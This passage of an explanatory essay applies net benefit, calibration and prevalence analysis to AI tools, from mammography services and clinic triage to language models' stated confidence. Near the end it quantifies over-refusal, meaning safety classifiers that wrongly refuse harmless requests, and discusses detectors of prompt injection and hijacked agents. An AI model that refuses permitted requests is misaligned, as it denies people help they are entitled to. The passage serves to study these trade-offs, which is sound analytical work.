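*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to releasing a whole AI model, but with much more lopsided stakes. It considers a regulator who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. The regulator should hold the model back unless the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower, a threshold of about 1%. This threshold determines how much testing is enough. Starting from even odds, the regulator would need at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm occurs at a rate of one in 100, and 92,097 if the rate is one in 10,000.

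### The Moscow mammography study

The study of three AI services by Pamova and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice of cut-off. It used mammograms of women over 40 taken at Moscow's public clinics between July 2020 and December 2022. The services, in seven versions altogether, had given the images a probability of disease. The researchers counted a woman as diseased if the radiologist's report put her in one of the suspicious categories. They had no biopsy results, so a "true positive" here means that both the AI service and a radiologist flagged the mammogram as suspicious.

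The paper compares two ways of choosing the cut-off. The first maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and gave a mean sensitivity of 64% and a mean specificity of 80%. The second is the paper's own method, which gave 87% and 49%. The paper calls this method net benefit, but it replaces the standard net benefit formula with two others, one combining true positives with true negatives and the other combining the two kinds of error, and puts the cut-off where the two curves cross. It doesn't require anyone to judge how bad a false alarm is. The abstract reports a threefold fall in false positives, but the discussion reports a threefold rise, and the drop in specificity confirms that they rose.

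The averages still allow a rough calculation of ordinary net benefit. Among 1,000 women, 29 of whom have the disease, the more sensitive cut-off catches about seven more cases and produces about 300 more false alarms, or 45 per extra case. It has a higher net benefit than the other cut-off only at thresholds below about 2.2%. Below about 0.8%, recalling every woman would be better still.

The paper's cost figures put the threshold close to these boundaries. Pamova and colleagues price a false alarm at up to 4,886 roubles (about $60), and treatment at 305,131 roubles for a stage 1 cancer and 553,038 for stage 3. If each catch moved a woman from stage 3 to stage 1, the threshold would be 1.9%, and the more sensitive cut-off would have a slightly higher net benefit. But about 2,957 of the 4,886 roubles pay for the screening itself, which is needed with or without a false alarm. Excluding that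 cost lowers the threshold to 0.8%, where recalling everyone does about as well. Other corrections would raise the threshold. Many suspicious mammograms turn out not to show cancer, so the average catch saves less than this, and the figures omit the woman's anxiety. Most women in the European survey accepted about seven false alarms per cancer, but it is unclear whether they would accept 45.

### When one group bears the harm

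A woman considering screening can weigh the harm and benefit for herself, because she might either have a disease caught or get a false alarm. In many uses of AI, the harm and benefit fall on different people. When a filter blocks a genuine payment, the customer bears the harm, while the bank or the shop gains from the frauds it stops. When a platform removes a lawful post, the author loses, while other people gain from the removal of harmful posts. The exchange rate then expresses how much harm to some people is worth how much benefit to others, and the answer may well depend on whom the analyst asks. Medicine can involve trades between people too. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, false positives delay treatment for patients who need it.

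Net benefit is the same however the false alarms are distributed. Suppose a platform with a threshold of 20% tests a filter that removes 100 harmful posts and 300 lawful ones, and most of the lawful ones are in a minority language:

| Posts | Harmful posts removed | Lawful posts removed | Benefit minus weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority language | 10 | 240 | 10 − 60 = −50 |
| All others | 90 | 60 | 90 − 15 = 75 |
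| Total | 100 | 300 | 100 − 75 = 25 |

The filter is worth using if judged by total net benefit, although speakers of the minority language would be much better off without it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has criticised the effects of automated moderation on particular groups for more than a decade. In its response to Meta's change, EFF names LGBTQ+ and Palestine advocates among those concerned and asks the company to cover more languages. Calculating net benefit separately for each group would reveal a loss like the one in the table, but would not settle whether that loss is acceptable. It would also still credit each removal to the poster's group, even if the readers who benefit belong to another.

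A ratio of harm to benefit also doesn't show how large either one is. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026), in *The continuous net benefit*, imagine a preventive drug whose harms and benefits are small for half of a population but a matter of life and death for the other half, who are frail. The harms and benefits could balance at a threshold of 10% in the first group and 11% in the second. The two groups would then be close together on a decision curve, even though almost all of the harm and benefit occurs in the second. When one organisation decides for several sites, the stakes can differ between sites in the same way.

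### When nobody agrees on the threshold

People who can't agree on a threshold can often agree on a range, and they should set it before anyone draws the decision curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, advises researchers to choose the range with clinical experts and patient focus groups. Most tools are the best option at some thresholds, and an analyst who has seen the curve can find reasons to focus on those. With the Moscow averages, for example, a report limited to thresholds of 1% to 2% would favour the more sensitive cut-off, and one limited to 3% to 8% would favour the less sensitive one.

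*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) sets its cost ratios in advance in this way. It tests models that advise whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal sequence or outside it, using seven ratios that correspond to thresholds from 10% to 91%. Its main results count wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out. The threshold t for keeping it in is therefore two thirds, which is above 50% because the false positive is the worse error.

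Where the best tool changes within the range, analysts may want one number that covers all of it, and statisticians disagree about which. One candidate is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the condition is present, 0 if not). Lower is better. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, reject it as a guide to clinical use because it can put tools in the wrong order. One of their examples is a disease that is deadly if missed and easy to cure, with a prevalence of 20%:

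| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.090 |

Any sensible doctor would choose the sensitive test for such a disease, and comparing net benefit at a 5% threshold leads to the same choice. The Brier score, however, is far better for the specific test. It is also better for a model that badly understates everyone's risk than for treating everybody, even though treating everybody would be a reasonable policy for this disease.

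Flores and colleagues explain why. They define regret as the average cost of a tool's errors when a false positive costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c:

R(c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

Here c is the same number as the threshold t, and net benefit follows from regret:

NB(c) = π − R(c)/(1 − c)

For the clinic's message system at 10%, regret is 0.1 × 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.0185, and 0.05 − 0.0185/0.9 gives a net benefit of 0.029, as before. Apart from a constant factor, the Brier score is the average of this regret over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. In the table above, the two tests tie at 20%, and the specific test is better at every higher threshold, which is four fifths of the scale. A doctor would consider almost none of those higher thresholds for a deadly, curable disease. Assel and colleagues object to the wrong rankings. Flores and colleagues trace the problem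 to implausible thresholds and conclude that the average should cover a narrower range.

The bounded Brier score covers only the plausible range of thresholds. For a range of 5% to 20%, the analyst changes every prediction below 5% to 5% and every prediction above 20% to 20%, calculates the squared errors, and subtracts the errors that perfect predictions would still have after the same treatment. Flores and colleagues tried it on models of breast cancer risk. Guidelines disagree about the risk at which to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, with published thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained with a 2% threshold in mind, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four (0.0415 against 0.0263) but the best bounded score (0.000545 against 0.000662). Small changes to the limits kept it first, but widening them towards the full scale eventually put it last, so a careless choice of range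 could reverse the result.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Assel and colleagues use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, and they did not test versions of it that weight errors differently. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends reporting the score alongside other measures, with net benefit or a decision curve to show clinical usefulness.

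Averaging net benefit over the range assumes that catching a case is worth the same to every user, and this assumption can change which tool comes out ahead. Suppose half of a tool's users have a threshold of 10% and half have 50%. Tool A catches two more cases per 1,000 than tool B at 10%, tool B catches three more than tool A at 50%, and their false positives are equal. Averaging net benefit favours B by 3 to 2. If instead the harm of a false positive is the same for every user, catching a case is worth nine false positives at 10% and one at 50%, and A wins by 18 to 3.

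Millard and colleagues compare these assumptions with the ones behind cost curves, which plot expected loss against the relative cost of errors. The original cost curve uses the best possible cut-off at each point, which overstates the tool's performance because nobody knows that cut-off in advance. The Brier curve uses the threshold t itself as the cut-off, and the area under it is the Brier score. It sets the cost of a missed case at 2(1 − t) and of a false alarm at 2t, so the two add up to 2. Net benefit fixes the cost of a missed case at 1 and lets the cost of a false alarm rise with t.

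Neither pattern fits medicine in general. Older men tend to have a higher threshold for prostate biopsy because complications are more likely and they have fewer years of life to gain. The harm from missing a cancer therefore falls as the threshold rises, which contradicts the assumption behind averaging net benefit. This is closer to the pattern behind the Brier curve, but matches it only if the harm from an unnecessary biopsy rises at the same rate as the harm from a missed cancer falls. Millard and colleagues advise working out the harms for the case at hand.

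### When the response comes in degrees

A doctor who knows a patient's risk of heart disease can suggest exercise, arrange more frequent check-ups or prescribe statins, and each response has its own threshold. Their net benefits should not be added directly, because the value of catching a case depends on the response that follows. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks and strokes as statins do, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues give its net benefit half the weight before adding it.

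Their continuous net benefit extends this to a range of responses. At each threshold, it multiplies net benefit by B, the value of a true positive for the response that begins there, and adds up the results across the range. The same calculation can cover one treatment for patients with different thresholds if the analyst also weights each threshold by the share of patients who hold it. The frail patients with an 11% threshold would then count for much more than the group at 10%.

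Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to data from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. For lifestyle advice and monitoring at risks of roughly 5% to 10%, their full model had a continuous net benefit of 8.3 true positives per 100 people. A version that showed only whether a patient's risk was above or below 10% scored 8.2, so the finer detail added almost nothing. A smaller model and a simple checklist of risk markers both scored 7.3, although for statins at the 10% threshold the checklist did slightly better than the smaller model, by 6.7 to 6.5. The researchers expect larger differences where the range is wider or the models are less alike, and they recommend using the measure to supplement decision curves, not replace them.

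A payment filter that asks for a passcode at one level of suspicion and blocks the payment at a higher one has the same structure, as does a system that passes doubtful cases to a person. But the published examples are all about heart disease. The sum also works only if the responses don't interfere with each other, or if the analyst counts only what each adds to the one before. It requires more judgement than an ordinary decision curve, because someone has to estimate how the value of catching a case changes from one response to the next. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues accept that the number has no clinical meaning if nobody can estimate this even roughly.

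## How miscalibrated probabilities change the verdict

In the net benefit formula, the threshold t sets the weight of a false alarm and is also the cut-off for flagging a case. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) separates these uses because the cut-off works as intended only if the model's probabilities are right. Suppose a nurse has good reasons for a threshold of 10%, but only 4% of the messages that the AI system rates at 10% are urgent. She will then open messages that, by her own standard, she should leave in the queue.

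### Which cases end up on the wrong side

*Calibration of risk prediction models* (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015) describes miscalibration with an equation that converts stated probabilities into true ones:

log-odds of the true probability = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A well-calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. When b is 1, the model overestimates every risk if a is negative and underestimates every risk if a is positive. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, with low estimates too low and high estimates too high. Statisticians call this overfitting because the usual cause is a model that is too complex for the available data and picks up random noise. A slope above 1, called underfitting, means that the probabilities are too close to the average.

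The table below shows how miscalibration affects decisions when 20% of cases have the condition. The overestimating and underestimating models are off by one unit of log-odds. The overfitted model has a calibration slope of 0.5, the underfitted model has a slope of 2, and both are correct at a predicted probability of 20%.

| Type | True risk when the model states 10% | True risk when it states 50% | Mistake at t = 10% | Mistake at t = 50% |
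|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 4% | 27% | Flags true risks of 4% to 10% | Flags true risks of 27% to 50% |
| Underestimation | 23% | 73% | Misses true risks of 10% to 23% | Misses true risks of 50% to 73% |
| Overfitting | 14% | 33% | Misses true risks of 10% to 14% | Flags true risks of 33% to 50% |
| Underfitting | 5% | 80% | Flags true risks of 5% to 10% | Misses true risks of 50% to 80% |

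All of these mistakes reduce net benefit, but only some can make the model worse than having no model. When t is below the prevalence, the better default is to act on every case, and the model does worse than that only if the unflagged cases have the condition more often than t. Overestimation can't cause this, because the unflagged cases are even safer than predicted. Underestimation and overfitting can, because they leave cases unflagged whose true risk is above t. When t is above the prevalence, the better default is to act on no cases, and overestimation and overfitting can make the model worse than that by flagging cases whose true risk is below t. Underfitting makes the less harmful mistake whether t is above or below the prevalence.

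*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of overestimation from a study of two million British patients. Two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776), but only QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Fewer than 20% of people develop the disease within ten years, so the default to beat was treating nobody. According to Van Calster and Vickers, NICE Framingham did worse than treating nobody at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

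### A simulation and a cancer model

Van Calster and Vickers measured these effects by simulating 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate (1%, 20% or 70%) and AUC (six values from 0.57 to 0.998). They could calculate every patient's true risk, so they began with perfectly calibrated probabilities and then distorted them by changing a or b, which did not alter the AUC.

Miscalibration lowered net benefit in every setting, except at the single threshold where an overfitted or underfitted model predicts the correct probability. The loss was smaller for models with a higher AUC and at thresholds near the event rate. Overestimation, underestimation and overfitting sometimes made a model worse than a default, on the sides of the event rate described above, but underfitting never did.

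We can work through one of their settings by hand, using an event rate of 20%, an AUC of 0.76 and a threshold of 10%. In every 1,000 patients, the calibrated model flags 181 of the 200 true cases, along with 498 false positives. Its net benefit is 0.126, compared with 0.111 for acting on every patient. If the model understates every risk by one unit of log-odds, it flags 124 true cases and 196 false positives, and its net benefit falls to 0.103. The hospital would then do better to act on every patient than to use the model, although the AUC is still 0.76.

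The simulation also tested adding a new marker to an existing model. A marker that raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 could still lower net benefit at some thresholds if the enlarged model was miscalibrated. In practice, it is also easy to overestimate a marker's value. If researchers use an old model unchanged but fit the enlarged one to their own new data, the old model may be miscalibrated on that data and the new one won't be. Part of the improvement attributed to the marker then comes from the difference in calibration.

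Van Calster and Vickers' case study concerns men treated with chemotherapy for testicular cancer that has spread. Surgeons often remove lymph nodes afterwards because the nodes may still contain cancer cells or teratoma, another type of tumour. If the nodes contain only benign tissue, removing them brings no benefit. The study's model predicts benign tissue from five measurements, so acting on a positive prediction means skipping surgery. Van Calster and Vickers developed the model on 150 patients in Norway and tested it on 315 in Indiana, where the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the calibration slope was 0.53, a clear sign of overfitting.

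In Indiana the model was worse than skipping surgery for everyone at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than operating on everyone at thresholds from 65% to 90%. The upper range probably matters more, because a false positive leaves a tumour in place and most doctors would presumably want a high probability of benign tissue before they cancelled an operation. After Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated the model, its net benefit no longer fell below that of operating on everyone or on no one. But they recalibrated it on the same 315 patients they used to draw the new decision curve, so the correction might work less well on other patients.

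### Splitting net benefit into enrichment and calibration

Hoessly's version of the formula, with s for the share of cases flagged and Y for the positive predictive value, is NB = s/(1 − t) × (Y − t). It can also show how much of a model's net benefit depends on its probabilities being right. Let p be the average probability that the model states for the flagged cases. Adding and subtracting p inside the bracket gives two terms:

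NB = s/(1 − t) × (p − t) + s/(1 − t) × (Y − p)

Net benefit can be split into two terms. Hoessly calls the first the enrichment term. It is the net benefit the model would have if its stated probabilities were right on average among the cases it flags. The second, the calibration term, corrects for the difference between those probabilities and the actual outcomes.

Suppose a model flags 20% of cases at a threshold of 10%. The flagged cases have an average stated risk of 25%, but only 8% of them turn out to have the condition. The multiplier is 0.20/0.90, or 0.222. The enrichment term is 0.222 × (0.25 − 0.10) = +0.033, and the calibration term is 0.222 × (0.08 − 0.25) = −0.038. Net benefit is about −0.004, slightly worse than acting on no cases. A team that looked only at the model's output would expect to gain the equivalent of 33 true positives per 1,000 cases, and could not discover the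 error until outcomes came in. If 18% of the flagged cases had the condition, the model would still overstate their risk, but its net benefit would be +0.018.

A model can have a positive calibration term and still have a lower net benefit than acting on all cases. A positive term means that flagged cases have the condition more often than the model predicts, and the model may also underestimate risk for the cases it doesn't flag. In the simulated example of underestimation, 39% of flagged patients had the condition, but so did 11.1% of unflagged patients. Both rates were above the 10% threshold, so acting on all patients had a higher net benefit than using the model.

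Hoessly concludes from the multiplier that miscalibration matters most when a model flags many cases and when the threshold is low. The second claim holds only because models usually flag more cases at low thresholds. For a fixed share of cases flagged, the multiplier rises with the threshold t.

### How much calibration is enough

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, by Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, sets out four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average stated risk match the overall event rate. Weak calibration requires a = 0 and b = 1 in the equation above. Moderate calibration requires the condition to occur in 10% of the cases rated at 10%, in 30% of those rated at 30%, and so on. Strong calibration requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, an aim Van Calster and colleagues consider utopian.

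Moderate calibration is enough to avoid harm in expectation. Every flagged case has a stated probability of at least t. If each stated probability is right on average, at least a share t of the flagged cases should have the condition, so the model does no worse than acting on none. Likewise, less than a share t of the unflagged cases should have the condition, so the model does no worse than acting on all. Weak calibration does not guarantee this because a and b describe only the general trend. The true risks can still be higher than stated in one part of the range and lower in another, including around t.

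The guarantee is about the average case in the whole population, and Hoessly constructs an example in which the model harms both men and women. The threshold is 50%, and the model gives every patient a probability of either 80% or 20%:

| Group | Stated risk | Number | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 40% |
| Women | 80% | 40 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 60% |

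Across men and women combined, patients rated at 80% have an 80% risk, and those rated at 20% have a 20% risk. The model is therefore moderately calibrated, and overall it beats both treating everyone and treating no one. But the men it flags have a true risk of only 40%, so men would be better off if doctors treated no men. Women it doesn't flag have a true risk of 60%, so women would be better off if doctors treated all women.

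Moderate calibration isn't necessary either, as the ovarian tumour model showed. An underfitted model that predicts risks of 80% and 20% when the true risks are 90% and 10% is never worse than a default.

Checking for moderate calibration takes a lot of data. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues recommend at least 200 cases with the condition and 200 without it, or 100 of each to estimate only a and b. The Indiana test had only about 85 patients with benign tissue, which is below both minimums. A clinic where 5% of messages are urgent would need about 4,000 messages with known outcomes to get 200 urgent ones, and the Moscow mammography services, with a prevalence of 2.9%, would need nearly 7,000 women. Even then, few of those cases may have probabilities close to t, where errors are most likely to change decisions.

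### Recalibrating or moving the cut-off

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that better matches the outcomes. The simplest version adjusts a, which corrects the average probability. Also adjusting b corrects probabilities that are too extreme or too moderate, and refitting the whole model can correct errors in how it weighs individual characteristics. It's hard to guess which correction a site will need. The 2019 *Calibration* paper describes a model of coronary artery disease that overstated the risk at a hospital in Innsbruck, even though the disease was more common there (44% of patients) than among the patients used to develop the model (31%). Refitting the model improved its calibration.

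For one decision with one threshold, moving the cut-off can have the same effect as recalibrating the model. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that if a recalibration never reverses the order of two cases, any cut-off on the new probabilities has an equivalent on the old ones. For the overestimating model in the table at the start, a predicted risk of 23% corresponds to a true risk of 10%. Flagging cases at a predicted 23% therefore selects the same cases as recalibrating the model and flagging them at 10%.

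Adjusting for miscalibration moves only the cut-off, because a false alarm does as much harm as before. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm still counts as 1/9 (about 0.11) of a true positive. An analyst who used the adjusted cut-off of 23% as t in the net benefit formula would wrongly count each false alarm as 0.30 of a true positive.

The two remedies, correcting the probabilities and changing the cut-off, differ when people with different thresholds use the model, since each would need a new cut-off, or when doctors tell patients their risk. They also differ when the correction changes the order of cases. In Hoessly's example, correcting the probabilities separately for men and women would move women rated at 20% above men rated at 80%, which no single cut-off on the original ratings could do.

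Millard and colleagues suggest a way to see how much recalibration could help. At each threshold, they plot the net benefit from the best possible cut-off, and they call the resulting curve an upper envelope. The distance between this envelope and the ordinary decision curve is the most net benefit that an order-preserving recalibration could add. In their simulated example, the distance was substantial for thresholds between 10% and 60%. Like the original cost curve, the envelope overstates the possible gain.

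When a team expects miscalibration but doesn't know its direction, it can use the cut-off that Rothblum and Yona calculate to limit the worst possible loss. If no stated probability is off by more than 10 percentage points, the cut-off should stay at the threshold t when t is between 10% and 90%. When t is 8%, the cut-off should drop to 6%, and when t is 5% or less, the safest policy is to act on everyone. The cut-off drops because, at a low threshold, a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm. If the error is 10 points only on average, and can be larger at some probabilities, the adjustment is larger.

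The cautious cut-off was tested on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, and at some thresholds it was worse than a default strategy for that group. The cautious cut-off effectively removed this harm. But when there was plenty of training data and the assumed error was too large, it lost more net benefit than it saved.

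### Whether language models' stated confidence can be used

A language model will state a probability if asked, but comparing that number with t can mislead if the number is miscalibrated. Most tests of such numbers measure how confident a model is in its own answer, whereas net benefit uses the probability of the condition. For a yes-or-no question, one can be converted to the other, so a model that is 98% confident that a message isn't urgent gives a 2% probability that it is. An overconfident model therefore states low probabilities that are too low and high ones that are too high. This corresponds to overfitting, which can make a tool worse than either default. It also leads an AI system to keep cases that it should pass to a person. Underconfidence corresponds to underfitting and is much safer.

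In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on average, with a stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The calibration errors that Scale AI publishes for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, may therefore exaggerate the overconfidence to expect on routine work.

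Newer models vary widely in how well calibrated they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents to search, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of its answers were correct. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the answers it rated at 90% or more, where its confidence averaged 94.5% and 94.8% were correct, but only 13 of the 20 answers it rated at 80% to 89% were correct. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 also became slightly overconfident in the answers it rated at 90% or more. The test is small, and an audit found that the grading program had marked some correct answers as wrong, so the real gaps may be narrower.

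If the clinic's AI system were as miscalibrated as GPT-5.6-sol, it would give the messages it called not urgent a 2% chance of being urgent when the true figure was 17%. A nurse who opens messages with at least a 10% chance of being urgent would leave them all in the queue when she should open them all. The real error rate would probably be lower because most messages are plainly routine, but the clinic can't know that without checking.

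ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than random guessing with an honest 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. The Brier score also depends on how often a model is right, so it doesn't isolate calibration. The direction of the errors is more informative here: Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best scorers, was underconfident on all four types of question. The worst scorer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's most recent models in the test, so a newer release isn't a guarantee of better calibration.

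*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors on proof tasks of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. It describes only these three as respectable. Even an error of 0.12 is large compared with a 10% threshold. A clinic that knew only this error about its system would have to open nearly every message under Rothblum and Yona's worst-case rule.

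Low thresholds also require finer differences in probability than many models give. Michael and colleagues had models estimate a person's age at death and the probability that the estimate was close enough. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of answers, and the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so in 61%. A model that can output 0% or 5% but nothing in between is little help when the threshold is 2%.

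In the same task, the models gave an average probability of 34% to being within one year, when the true figure was about 10%. For being within 20 years, they gave 81%, when the true figure was 92%. These probabilities are too moderate, as happens with underfitting, but the same models were overconfident on other tasks. A correction fitted to one task could therefore make the probabilities worse on another. The reasoning models' stated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones here, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

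Anyone applying t to a language model's probabilities should therefore recalibrate them on cases from the intended use and test the result on other cases. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) does this for three models that predict eight diseases from medical records. Before recalibration, their Brier scores were worse than those from giving every patient the average risk. Recalibration improved the scores, and at the thresholds tested, all three models then had a higher net benefit than referring every patient for review. Referring everyone is a meaningful baseline at thresholds below the prevalence, but above it the stronger baseline is referring nobody.

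Recalibration can't help if a model gives every case nearly the same number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A model's internal activity may contain better information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds well-calibrated signals of accuracy there that are almost unrelated to the model's stated confidence. Companies that sell a model as an online service often don't provide the access needed to read these signals. A clinic without that access can ignore the stated confidence and treat the model as a yes-or-no tool, but the model will then flag the same cases whatever the nurse's threshold.

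## How prevalence changes the verdict

The clinic's AI system beats both defaults when 5% of messages are urgent. Suppose a second clinic, with healthier patients, buys the same system and uses the same 10% threshold. The system still flags 80% of urgent messages and leaves 90% of the others unflagged, but only 1% of this clinic's messages are urgent. For every 1,000 messages, it catches eight urgent ones and raises 99 false alarms, whose harm equals the benefit of 11 catches. Net benefit is −0.003, below the zero from flagging no messages, so the second clinic should not use the system.

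| Prevalence | Flagged messages that are urgent | AI system | Act on all | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | −0.003 | −0.100 | Act on none |
| 2% | 14% | 0.005 | −0.089 | AI system |
| 5% | 30% | 0.029 | −0.056 | AI system |
| 10% | 47% | 0.070 | 0.000 | AI system |
| 30% | 77% | 0.232 | 0.222 | AI system |
| 40% | 84% | 0.313 | 0.333 | Act on all |

### Break-even prevalence

The system ties with acting on none when its catches exactly balance its weighted false alarms:

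sensitivity × π = (1 − specificity) × (1 − π) × t/(1 − t)

Rearranging gives the lower limit, expressed as odds:

π/(1 − π) = [(1 − specificity)/sensitivity] × t/(1 − t)

For the clinic this is 0.1/0.8 × 1/9, or 1 to 72, which is a prevalence of 1.4%.

It ties with acting on all when the interruptions it saves, weighted in the same way, balance the urgent messages it misses. This gives the upper limit:

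π/(1 − π) = [specificity/(1 − sensitivity)] × t/(1 − t)

The break-even odds that a message is urgent are 0.9/0.2 × 1/9, or 1 to 2, which corresponds to a prevalence of 33.3%. Above that prevalence, so many messages are urgent that the nurses do better to open all of them.

A higher threshold raises both prevalence limits. At a threshold of 20%, they are 3.0% and 52.9%. The odds at the upper limit are 36 times the odds at the lower limit at every threshold, because that ratio depends only on sensitivity and specificity.

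*Applicability Area* (Liu, Wei and Lehmann) derives the same limits and includes the burden of running the tool. If the clinic sets that burden at 0.01 true positives per message, the range of prevalence in which the tool is useful narrows to between 2.6% and 30%. (The printed formulas reverse the sign of the burden, which would make a more burdensome test useful over a wider range.) The paper proposes ranking models by the width of this range, added up over all cut-offs. On a diabetes dataset, the model that ranked first of 40 by this measure ranked 23rd by AUC. But the measure rewards usefulness at prevalences that may never occur at a given site, much as the ordinary Brier score counts thresholds that no doctor would use.

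### Balanced tests and rare harms

Test sets often contain a far higher proportion of positive cases than real traffic does. Suppose a detector of harmful chatbot requests has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% (invented figures). On a test set where half the requests are harmful, 99% of its flags are correct.

Now suppose that one real request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, the detector stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones and refuses 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.94% of the requests it flags are harmful. Blocking flagged requests is better than letting everything through only if stopping one harmful request is worth at least about 105 wrongful refusals. That many refusals may be justified to withhold help with a biological weapon but not to prevent a rude poem.

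Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a policy close to acting on every request. Because misuse could be catastrophic, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries sent to a less capable model. In the illustrative example, refusing all million requests would stop five more harmful ones than the detector does, with about 198,000 extra refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. Such a policy is easier to justify when queries go to a weaker model, because this does less harm than refusing them. In August 2026 Anthropic updated the safeguards, and biology queries sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

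Some companies publish base rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. At 0.05%, a detector as accurate as the illustrative one would raise 21 false alarms for each correct flag. That seems acceptable if the response is to show a helpline number. The estimates are higher when OpenAI counts people, at 0.07% of weekly users for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company therefore has to decide whether a case is a message or a person, and measure sensitivity and specificity on the same unit.

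Published refusal rates are also much lower than the 1% in the example. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that Anthropic's newer safety classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic to one of its models, against 0.38% for the first version. These rates include justified refusals. If, for illustration, one request in 10,000 were harmful and each version caught 95% of those, the first would make about 39 wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped and the newer one about four. When harm is rare, a small gain in specificity can therefore prevent many wrongful refusals.

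Whether a false-positive rate is too high depends on the prevalence and the exchange rate. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a detector of prompt injections (instructions planted in text that an AI system reads). PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, a rate the paper describes as too high for practical use. At a threshold of 10%, using PromptGuard would be better than having no detector if attacks made up more than 1.4% of inputs. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares injection detectors at a false-positive rate of 1%, on the grounds that real systems see harmless text far more often than attacks. However, the same 1% rate produced the 105 wrongful refusals per stopped request described above.

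### Reweighting a test set

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its share. In their main test, with 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones, a simple detector had an AUC of 0.879 and about 80% of its alerts were right. If attacks made up 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts would be right.

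A team can make this adjustment without collecting a new test set. It multiplies the counts for true cases and for other cases by each group's share of cases at the site divided by its share in the test set. To move the clinic's results from 5% to 1% prevalence, the weights are 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 for urgent messages and 0.99/0.95 = 1.042 for the rest. The 40 catches become 8 and the 95 false alarms become 99, which gives the second clinic's net benefit of −0.003.

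The alternative is to discard positive cases until their share matches the site's, but this wastes data. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and the confidence interval for the simple detector was about two and a half times as wide as in the later version.

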